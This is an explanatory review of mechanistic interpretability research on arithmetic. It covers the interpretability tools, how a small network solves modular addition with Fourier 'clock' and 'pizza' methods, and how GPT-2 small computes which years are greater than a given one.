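# How pre-trained language models do arithmetic and comparison, and how this differs from small networks trained on modular addition

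## What is being compared, and with what tools?

Language models such as GPT-2 and Llama can complete "6 + 8 =" with "14", although their developers trained them only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of ordinary writing. Since 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a neural network carries out internally, have studied how these models do arithmetic. Other researchers had already reverse-engineered, almost completely, small networks that learn one narrow arithmetic task from scratch, and a natural guess was that large language models do something similar.

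In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small, single-layer network on modular addition. Its inputs have the form "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the correct output is the remainder of a + b after division by 113. For 100 and 20, that is 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. The inputs contain no words or digits, and each number is a single arbitrary symbol.

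The other prompt is plain English, with no instruction to compare numbers: "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave it to GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and recorded which two digits it predicted next. Any number above 32 makes sense, and GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on those numbers.

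Networks like the one trained on addition modulo 113 are called toy models. GPT-2 is a pre-trained language model, which here means that it was trained on general text, with no special training on the task under study. Hanna and colleagues described a gap between the research on the two kinds of model. Studies of mathematics in pre-trained models were behavioural, so they established which problems the models get right but not how. Studies of networks' internal workings mostly used models trained directly on the task, such as the modular addition networks or the ones that Hupkes and colleagues had probed for hierarchical structure. A few papers had examined how pre-trained models represent numbers, but they gave no causal account of how the models use those representations to calculate.

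The gap exists partly because pre-trained models are harder to study. A researcher can run the toy model on every possible input, and its weights are used only for modular addition. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, and these also have to handle grammar, names and everything else in its training text.

### The parts of a transformer

Pre-trained language models and the small modular-addition networks are both transformers. A transformer language model takes its input as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary (GPT-2's has 50,257). A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. Each position in the prompt then has its own vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so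 at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

A layer has two halves. Its attention heads move information between positions, so that a head at the "=" can copy something from the position of the 8. Its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. A single neuron does something quite limited. It computes one number, its activation, from the vector at that position, and then adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by that activation. The MLP's output is the sum

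Σ aₙvₙ,

where the activation aₙ changes with the input and the direction vₙ never does. The toy network has 512 neurons, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 in every layer. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities.

Given "6 + 8 =", the model predicts the answer at the position of the "=". The MLPs there have no access to the positions of the 6 and the 8, so attention heads must first bring over the operands, or something that earlier layers have computed from them.

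### How numbers become tokens

GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token. It treats numbers like any other text, so which numbers become single tokens is haphazard. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), which examines GPT-3's similar tokenizer, gives the example of 710 and 711, where one may have its own token while the other does not.

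GPT-2 has single tokens for frequent years, such as multiples of 100 and those of the twentieth century, and splits rarer years in two. For example, 1732 becomes "17" and "32", but 1700 stays whole, so the model never gets "17" followed by "00" for that year in training. Hanna and colleagues therefore left all single-token years out of their year prompts.

Newer tokenizers split numbers more consistently. Llama 3 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, so each integer from 0 to 999 is a single token (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*). Gemma and Qwen give each digit its own token. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists the number 100 as three tokens in Gemma and Qwen and one in Llama 3.

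This changes the problem the network has to solve. Llama 3 must produce 14 as a single token. Qwen produces "1" and then "4", so it must determine whether there is a carry before it produces the units digit. Researchers looking for mechanisms often use only sums whose operands and result are single tokens, which is convenient but limits what they can find.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split longer numbers into chunks of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. If 3529456 is added to it, the answer, 11831536, becomes 118, 315 and 36. The first token of the answer is then in units of a hundred thousand, while the first token of each addend is in units of ten thousand. Singh and Strouse inserted commas to make the chunks run from the right, and the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent. Other separators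 worked about as well, which is evidence against the idea that commas help only because they are familiar.

### The tools, applied to 6 + 8

To study how Llama 3 gets from "6 + 8 =" to 14, researchers can start with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from the model's internal vectors. They would run many addition problems through the model, save the vector at the "=" after, say, layer 16, train the probe to predict the sum from that vector, and test it on problems left out of its training. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains the sum in a form the probe can read.

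Probe results depend on which quantity is being probed. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports probes for residues, the remainders after division by a given number. For example, the residue modulo 10 is the last digit. After ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic, the probes could already read the residues of both operands at the answer position. Residues of the sum became much more readable only with additional numerical training, so the operands can be readable at a position where their sum is not.

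The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's own unembedding matrix, as if the network ended there, to get a score for each token. If "14" has the highest score after layer 20, the model has largely computed the answer by then. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method and warned that it gives only a partial view, since an intermediate vector can contain information that does not show up in the token scores. Researchers also apply the lens to a single head or neuron to see which answers it makes more likely.

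Researchers can use probes and the logit lens to decode information from a model without changing it, but the model may not use that information to produce its answer. Showing that it does takes an intervention. Hanna and colleagues found that the vectors that transmit the start year in GPT-2 line up in order of year, a structure well suited to comparison. They then erased from the attention heads' output everything about the year that a linear probe could extract. GPT-2's score on the task, the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones, fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent. Some of the erased information presumably mattered, but about four fifths of the performance remained without it, perhaps because the MLPs can pick up the year in a non-linear form that the erasure leaves alone.

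**Ablation**, the bluntest tool, sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, to test whether the model still answers 14. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Zeroing also removes whatever else the component contributed, such as the information that the text is a sum, whereas an average over arithmetic prompts keeps the information those prompts share.

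**Activation patching** is more selective. Researchers run the model on "6 + 8 =" and save its activations. They then run it on "2 + 3 =", but overwrite the activation at one chosen place with the saved one. Without the patch, the answer is 5. If the chosen place carries the finished sum, the answer becomes 14; if it carries only the first operand, the answer becomes 6 + 3 = 9. Arithmetic suits this method unusually well because different hypotheses about what an activation carries predict different answers.

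The direction of the copy also affects what a patch tests. Copying an activation from a prompt with the behaviour of interest into one without it (denoising) tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way (noising) tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that an activation can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose one head brings the first operand to the "=" and another brings the second. Patching either head alone from "6 + 8 =" into "2 + 3 =" fails to produce 14, so neither is sufficient. Patching either one in the opposite direction destroys the 14, so both are necessary. If instead two heads each bring over the 8 and either is enough, breaking one changes nothing, so noising one part at a time misses both.

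Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts. Using "6 + 8 =" and "2 + 3 =" will not locate the part of the model that responds to the plus sign. That requires a pair such as "8 + 6 =" and "8 − 6 =".

A patched activation normally affects everything downstream of it, but **path patching** limits the effect to one route. For example, to test whether a head that brings the 8 to the "=" acts on the output through the MLP in layer 18 rather than directly, researchers give only that MLP the patched version of the head's output, give every other part the original, and check whether the answer changes. Hanna and colleagues used this method to trace, connection by connection, how GPT-2 handles the year prompt.

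The parts and connections that matter for a task make up a **circuit**, and **faithfulness** measures how much of the model's performance the circuit keeps when everything outside it is disabled. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, compute it as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅)).

NL is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. M is the full model, c is the circuit with all other components set to their averages, and ∅ is the model with every component set to its average. If NL is 1.0 for M, 0.92 for c and 0.2 for ∅, faithfulness is (0.92 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.9. Other papers measure faithfulness differently. Hanna and colleagues run the rest of GPT-2 on a different prompt instead of using averages, and report the share of the original task score that remains, so their percentages are not directly comparable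 with those of Nikankin and colleagues.

All these interventions work most naturally on whole components, but a network may spread one quantity over many neurons and use each neuron for several quantities. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "p and q" perfectly. Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden units mixes p and q. Swapping one unit's value between two inputs therefore gives wrong answers, unless the rotation is undone first.

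**Distributed alignment search**, or DAS, finds such a change of coordinates by training. The researcher first writes down a hypothesised algorithm with named variables, here the first operand, the second operand and the sum. Training then adjusts k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix R, while the model itself stays frozen. The aim is that replacing the part of a vector along those directions should have the effect that the algorithm predicts. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the patched vector as

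h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o),

where h_o comes from the original prompt, say "2 + 3 =", and h_c from "6 + 8 =". Everything outside the k directions stays as it was. If R is supposed to capture the sum, the target answer is 14; if it is supposed to capture the first operand, 9. The share of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. This counts as evidence of use, because the measure is a change in the output. But the directions are themselves a product of training, so the accuracy has to come from pairs outside the training set.

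### Numbers on circles

Much of the search inside language models has been for one particular structure, the Fourier feature. It represents a number n as a point on a circle with period T, at the coordinates

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

Counting upward moves the point around the circle, and it returns to its starting position after T steps. A single circle therefore represents only n modulo T. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the interpretability research company Goodfire, uses 17 as its example. The table shows where 17 falls on four circles, with two other numbers for comparison.

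| Period of the circle | Residue of 17 | Angle of 17 | Residue of 16 | Residue of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 16 | 27 |

The numbers 17 and 27 share the same position on each of the three small circles, so only the circle of period 100 separates them. The numbers 16 and 17 are easy to confuse on the period-100 circle, where they are 3.6 degrees apart, but they are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. Goodfire suggests that this is why models have small circles even though the period-100 circle could in principle distinguish all numbers below 100, but it treats the question as open.

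Addition works separately on each circle. For 6 + 8, the residues modulo 5 are 1 and 3, which add to 4. Modulo 10, they are 6 and 8, which add to 14, leaving a residue of 4. Modulo 2, both are 0, so their sum is 0. The only number below 100 that matches all three results and is at position 14 on the largest circle is 14.

To find the circles, Feucht and colleagues train two linear probes for each period, one for the sine and one for the cosine. The probes show that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it. Goodfire therefore describes its display of the circles in Llama as correlational evidence, and also tests whether moving the points to new positions changes the answer to match. The toy network also places its numbers on circles, but their periods derive from 113 and are unrelated to ten.

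## How does a small network trained only on modular addition solve it?

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 has one layer with four attention heads, and it represents each number as an embedding of 128 entries. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes over the training pairs, with weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

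Early in training, the network learned to answer all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking. Memorised answers don't help with unseen pairs, so by then the network must have had some general method. Nanda and colleagues tried to work out that method from the network's weights.

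### Addition as rotation

The network represents each number with Fourier features, which are the coordinates of points on circles. On a circle of frequency k, adding one to a number moves its point k/113 of a full turn. The number a is therefore at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network relied on five such circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

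Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. The network has only the coordinates, though, so it needs the identities of school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Both require multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Attention does part of this. A head at the "=" splits its attention between the two numbers in proportions that depend on the numbers. In two of the four heads, these proportions vary as a wave of one frequency, and the vectors that the head copies vary as waves of the same frequency, so the output contains terms such as cos(wa)cos(wb). The other two heads mostly enlarge the circles. The neurons do the rest of the multiplication.

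The last step gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so this step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which means c is the correct remainder.

Take 100 + 20, whose remainder is 7, on the circle of frequency 14. The number 100 sits at 140.2 degrees and 20 at 172.0 degrees, so their coordinates are about (−0.77, 0.64) and (−0.99, 0.14). The identities give

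cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.77)(−0.99) − (0.64)(0.14) ≈ 0.67

sin(w(a+b)) = (0.64)(−0.99) + (−0.77)(0.14) ≈ −0.74

which is the point at 312.2 degrees, exactly where 7 sits.

One circle is not enough in practice. Moving 8 numbers along the circle of frequency 14 covers 112/113 of a turn, so 15 lands almost on the same point as 7 and scores 0.998. The table shows the total score across all five circles for four candidates, with the circles weighted equally for simplicity.

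| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum (from unrounded values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

All five waves peak together only at the right answer, so the lead of 7 over 15 grows from 0.002 to 3.6. Being numerically close to 7 doesn't raise a number's score, and 8 scores lowest of the four. The size of the lead matters because the softmax turns differences between scores into odds. With a lead of 0.002, the network would have to multiply all its scores by an enormous factor to be confident, which takes large weights that weight decay discourages.

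### The evidence from weights and ablations

The periodicity is visible in the weights. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, shows only six sizeable frequencies in the embedding matrix, and the later parts of the network use five of them. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the map from the neurons to the output scores with an error below 0.55 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto those ten directions, each result was close to a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), which explained between 93 and 98 per cent of its variance. The rotated point is therefore present in the neurons before the output step.

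Ablations show that the network depends on the five frequencies and the ten directions. The loss is zero for a perfectly confident correct answer and about 4.7 for random guessing among 113 options. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest is noise. Restricting the neurons' output to the ten directions halved the loss, and removing those directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

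For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a formula built from waves of a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons with the formula, the loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. They did not replace the other 79. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights learned the same algorithm, each with three or four frequencies, and the frequencies differed between networks.

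This leaves a puzzle about the neurons. Each one outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise (a rule called ReLU), and nothing in that rule multiplies two numbers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how a layer of neurons can manage it with no attention at all. Their main example is a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron settles on one frequency and receives the input

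cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ),

where the offset φ, the phase, differs between neurons. Their theory replaces ReLU with squaring, which makes the algebra easier to follow. The square of this input contains the cross term

2cos(wa+φ)cos(wb+φ) = cos(w(a+b)+2φ) + cos(w(a−b)).

The first part is the wanted sum, with the phase doubled. In the trained ReLU network, each neuron's output weights do have twice the phase of its input weights. The second part is unwanted, and so are the squares of the two separate cosines. But the neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so most of the unwanted terms cancel when the output sums over the neurons. He et al. call this majority voting. With squaring, the algebra leaves two false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, but they are half as high as the true one, so the right answer still scores highest.

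They also explain where the frequencies come from. Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and within each neuron the frequency with the largest initial size and the best-matched phases grows fastest until it dominates. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that the frequencies differed between runs.

### What happens during grokking

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track how much of it the network had learned during training, using two progress measures. **Restricted loss** keeps only the five key frequencies in the output scores, so it falls as the rotation method becomes good enough to answer on its own. **Excluded loss** removes those frequencies and measures the error on the training pairs, so it is low when the network has memorized those pairs. They found that training had three phases.

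- **Memorisation**, up to about epoch 1,400. The training loss and the excluded loss fall together, while the restricted loss stays high. The network fits the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, from about 1,400 to 9,400. The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly move. The answers to the training pairs come to depend on the circles.
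- **Cleanup**, from about 9,400 to 14,000. The total size of the weights drops sharply, and so does the test loss.

The sudden jump comes late in a gradual process. By then the network has built most of the general method, but memorised answers still interfere with it on unseen pairs. Weight decay removes them because the rotation method produces the same answers with smaller weights. This account relies on hindsight because both measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

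Grokking requires regularisation, meaning some pressure against needlessly complicated solutions, and a limited amount of data. Without any regularisation, the network never generalised. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could substitute for weight decay. When trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs, the network had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 30 to 50 per cent it grokked, and with 60 per cent or more it generalised immediately. The amount of data also mattered in ordinary five-digit addition. A small transformer grokked when it had only 700 training examples, but when it was given fresh random sums at every step, its training and test losses fell together.

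He and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They find that the network first memorises the training data, then generalises in two stages, during which weight decay prunes what is left over.

The embeddings change along with the behaviour. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues had already argued in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) that generalisation goes together with structure in the embeddings. Their work is among the earliest that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists as finding circles in networks trained on modular addition. Nanda and colleagues found a similar link when they measured how far the embedding matrix concentrates on a few frequencies. This concentration rose slowly at first and then steeply during cleanup, as the test loss fell. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse*, however, the last layer usually becomes visibly organised before the embeddings have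 settled.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the rotation method its now common name, the Clock, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and researchers later proposed a version of it for pre-trained models. They also found that small changes to the network lead to a different method. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are and so cannot multiply anything. Both learned the task and represented the numbers as points on circles.

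The network with constant attention averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and both midpoints fall on the straight line that joins 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices, hence the name Pizza. In symbols, the midpoint is

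cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The network then has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on and double its angle. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily compute an absolute value. The score for candidate c comes out as

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

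That factor is the method's weakness. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. With a prime modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network reached only 32.8 per cent accuracy with one of its main circles and 91.4 per cent with all three. It also had three other circles, on which pairs nearly opposite on the main circles lay close together, and with all six it made no errors. The Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100 per cent.

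The factor also helps to tell the methods apart. When only one circle was left in place, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Networks with strong attention mostly became Clocks, and those with weak attention mostly became Pizzas. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved towards stronger attention as the networks got wider. Some networks may combine the two methods on different circles.

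Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained fit neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed their test for circular embeddings. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which they left for later detailed analysis. This seems to conflict with the report by Nanda and colleagues that every network they trained with weight decay used some variant of the Fourier method if it generalised. The strictness of the test may explain part of the difference, since it requires the four largest components of the embedding to match pure waves almost perfectly.

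### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs, with an identity element that changes nothing and an inverse that undoes each element. Another example is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that small networks use the same method to combine two elements, whatever the group.

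They propose that the network uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the correct combination. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations in the plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), the score that Nanda and colleagues had found.

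Chughtai and colleagues tested this on seven groups, with both transformers and networks without attention. In the network they studied most closely, trained on the reorderings of five objects, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores, and deleting the rest did not raise the loss. The same three phases of grokking appeared. But the networks varied in which representations they learned, how many and in what order, even when only the random starting weights differed. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality, the idea that different networks learn the same solution, holds in a weak form, in which each network learns a somewhat arbitrary selection of circuits from a shared family.

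Researchers also disagree about whether the networks share a family of solutions. Stander and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found circuits that used cosets (equal-sized blocks that divide up a group) instead of matrix multiplication. This disagreement is about reorderings and does not affect the Fourier evidence for modular addition.

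### Is there one algorithm behind the variants?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) also start from cosets in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 (7 × 13) leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both sets.

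A prime such as 113 has no factors besides 1 and itself, but a neuron can still respond to an approximately regular set of numbers. On the circle of frequency 14, the numbers 7, 15 and 23 are next to each other, so a neuron tuned to that part of the circle responds to all three. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the right answer is the one consistent with all the groupings, as in the table above.

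Their evidence comes from networks with one to four layers, trained under many settings with both prime and composite moduli. In both Clock and Pizza networks, first-layer neurons responded to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, with none of the products that Nanda and colleagues had fitted. Later layers of the transformers did contain waves in a + b. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide 66, for which the approximate cosets become exact.

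They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, a probability of 90 per cent and δ = 0.1, the bound is 5.2, so six frequencies suffice, close to the five in Nanda and colleagues' main network. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of n, as did the number in the trained networks. The exceptions are networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn every available frequency. He and colleagues' network likewise used all 11 frequencies available modulo 23. McCracken and colleagues could not explain why a trainable embedding makes this difference.

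The claim is weaker than the word "universal" suggests, because McCracken and colleagues describe the approximate theorem as a template that Clocks and Pizzas fill in differently. Two networks can therefore share it and still compute their answers by different steps. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the steps do not differ much. They examined hundreds of trained networks, along with the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs to the published Clock's neurons filled a disc, just as in the Pizza, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of their variation. The inputs would have lain on a circle if the network had already added the angles by that point. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

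This is not independent confirmation, as all five of the first paper's authors are among the second's seven. Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, credits the approximate theorem with unifying all known addition algorithms. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) still lists it as a separate algorithm beside angle addition and the Pizza. Both statements come from surveys of earlier work, not new tests. He et al., a separate group, confirm that each neuron combines a wave in *a* with a wave in *b* at a single frequency, but their network has no attention, which is where the Clock and the Pizza are supposed to differ.

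## How does GPT-2 pick a year later than the one given?

When GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", most of its weights are presumably irrelevant to the task, unlike those of the modular-addition networks. Hanna and colleagues looked for the relevant ones. They chose a narrow prompt, found a small circuit and tested whether it worked alone. Much of the later research on pre-trained models follows the same steps.

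### The prompts and the scores

The prompts followed the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", with 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". YY, the last two digits of the start year, ran from 02 to 98. The dataset excluded years that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as single tokens, then the first and last remaining start year of each century, so every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer that could have appeared as a two-digit token in GPT-2's training data.

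On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2's most probable continuation was always a valid year. The model gave very little probability to years up to the start year, YY, and much more to the years just after it. The probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years later, which Hanna and colleagues think reflects how long wars and dynasties usually last in the training text.

They used two scores, where p(y) is the probability of the two-digit year y:

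probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

GPT-2 small had a probability difference of 81.7 per cent and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0 per cent. Cutoff sharpness guards against a trivial solution. A model that always answered 99 would have a perfect probability difference without reading the start year, but its cutoff sharpness would be zero for almost every prompt. A score of 6 per cent is better than it looks, because the model divides the valid probability among dozens of years and the year right after YY can only have a small part of it.

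Path patching also needs a second set of prompts to take activations from. This set replaces YY with "01", so 1732 becomes 1701. On the 1701 prompt, a component that raises the scores of later years will raise those of every year from 02 upwards. Patching its output from that prompt into a run on the 1732 prompt wrongly raises the scores of 02 to 32, so the probability difference falls. The size of the fall measures how much the model depends on that component having the right start year.

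### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Hanna and colleagues first looked for the components that directly affect GPT-2's output. Each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs adds to the final vector, so they could patch only the direct path from each one to the output scores, one at a time. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 had the largest effects, followed by head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9, where layers are numbered 0 to 11).

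The MLPs get the start year from attention heads, so Hanna and colleagues repeated the procedure to find which components each of the four MLPs depended on. MLP 11 depended mostly on the three MLPs before it, and MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depended on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 depended on six heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. The circuit therefore has seven heads and four MLPs, and the heads attend from the last position to the two digits of the start year.

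To test the circuit, they fed its connections the real prompts and the rest of the model the "01" prompts. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, which they report as 89.5 per cent of the original, and the cutoff was slightly sharper than in the intact model, at 8 per cent. When they swapped the two sets of prompts, the probability difference fell to −36.6 per cent, so GPT-2 now put more probability on impossible years than on possible ones. Other circuits of similar size and location did very badly if they had no unbroken path from the start year through an attention head and an MLP to the output.

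In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues trace the year back to earlier parts of the model. The heads copy it from the vector at the YY position, which MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 build from the token's embedding. This longer circuit scored 71.5 per cent. It isn't quite complete, because the researchers left intact the inputs to the heads' queries, which help determine where the heads attend.

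### Heads supply the year and MLPs compare

The logit lens shows that the heads and the MLPs do different things. When the start year in the prompt is 1732, the output of a head in the circuit raises the score of "32" above that of every other token in the vocabulary, even though 32 is a wrong answer because the end year must be later. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the heads only mark the start year for the MLPs downstream, which do the comparison.

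The MLPs also differ from one another. The table shows the drop in performance from using the "01" prompts only on an MLP's direct route to the output, and from using them only on its routes through later MLPs.

| MLP | What its output raises | Fall, direct route | Fall, through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A diagonal pattern that follows the start year | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
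| 10 | Years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Roughly the first 50 years after the start year | Its only route | None |

MLP 8 mostly prepares input for the other MLPs, MLP 10 mostly affects the answer directly, and MLP 11 seems to add an upper limit on the event's length. GPT-2 compares the years in stages over several layers, which is one reason its method is harder to write down than the toy network's formula.

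### The neurons of MLP 10

Hanna and colleagues then looked inside MLP 10, the clearest case, by patching the direct effect of each of its 3,072 neurons on the output. For most neurons, switching to the wrong input barely changed the score. Researchers later found a similar sparseness among neurons for arithmetic.

GPT-2 needs several neurons together to compute "greater than", because each neuron's output direction is fixed, while the right pattern of scores has a different shape for every start year. As an invented example, suppose neuron A fires only if the start year is 25 or later, and adds one point to the score of every year above 25. Neurons B and C do the same with 50 and 75. If the start year is 60, A and B fire, so years up to 25 get no points, 26 to 50 get one, and 51 onwards get two. The highest scores should start just after 60 instead of just after 50, and more neurons with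 other boundaries would bring them closer to that.

The neurons in MLP 10, which Hanna and colleagues studied most closely, affect the years' scores in varied and irregular ways. The fourth most important neuron raises the scores of later years whatever the start year is. The tenth lowers the scores of all years when the start year is in roughly the last decade of the century, where few valid answers remain. The third has no effect for start years ending in about 10 to 50 and a distinct pattern for the others. Added together, the contributions of the ten most important neurons produced a recognisable but imperfect "greater than". With the top 100 or 200, scores consistently rose from the start year to the year after it. The researchers saw neurons combine in the same kind of way in the other MLPs.

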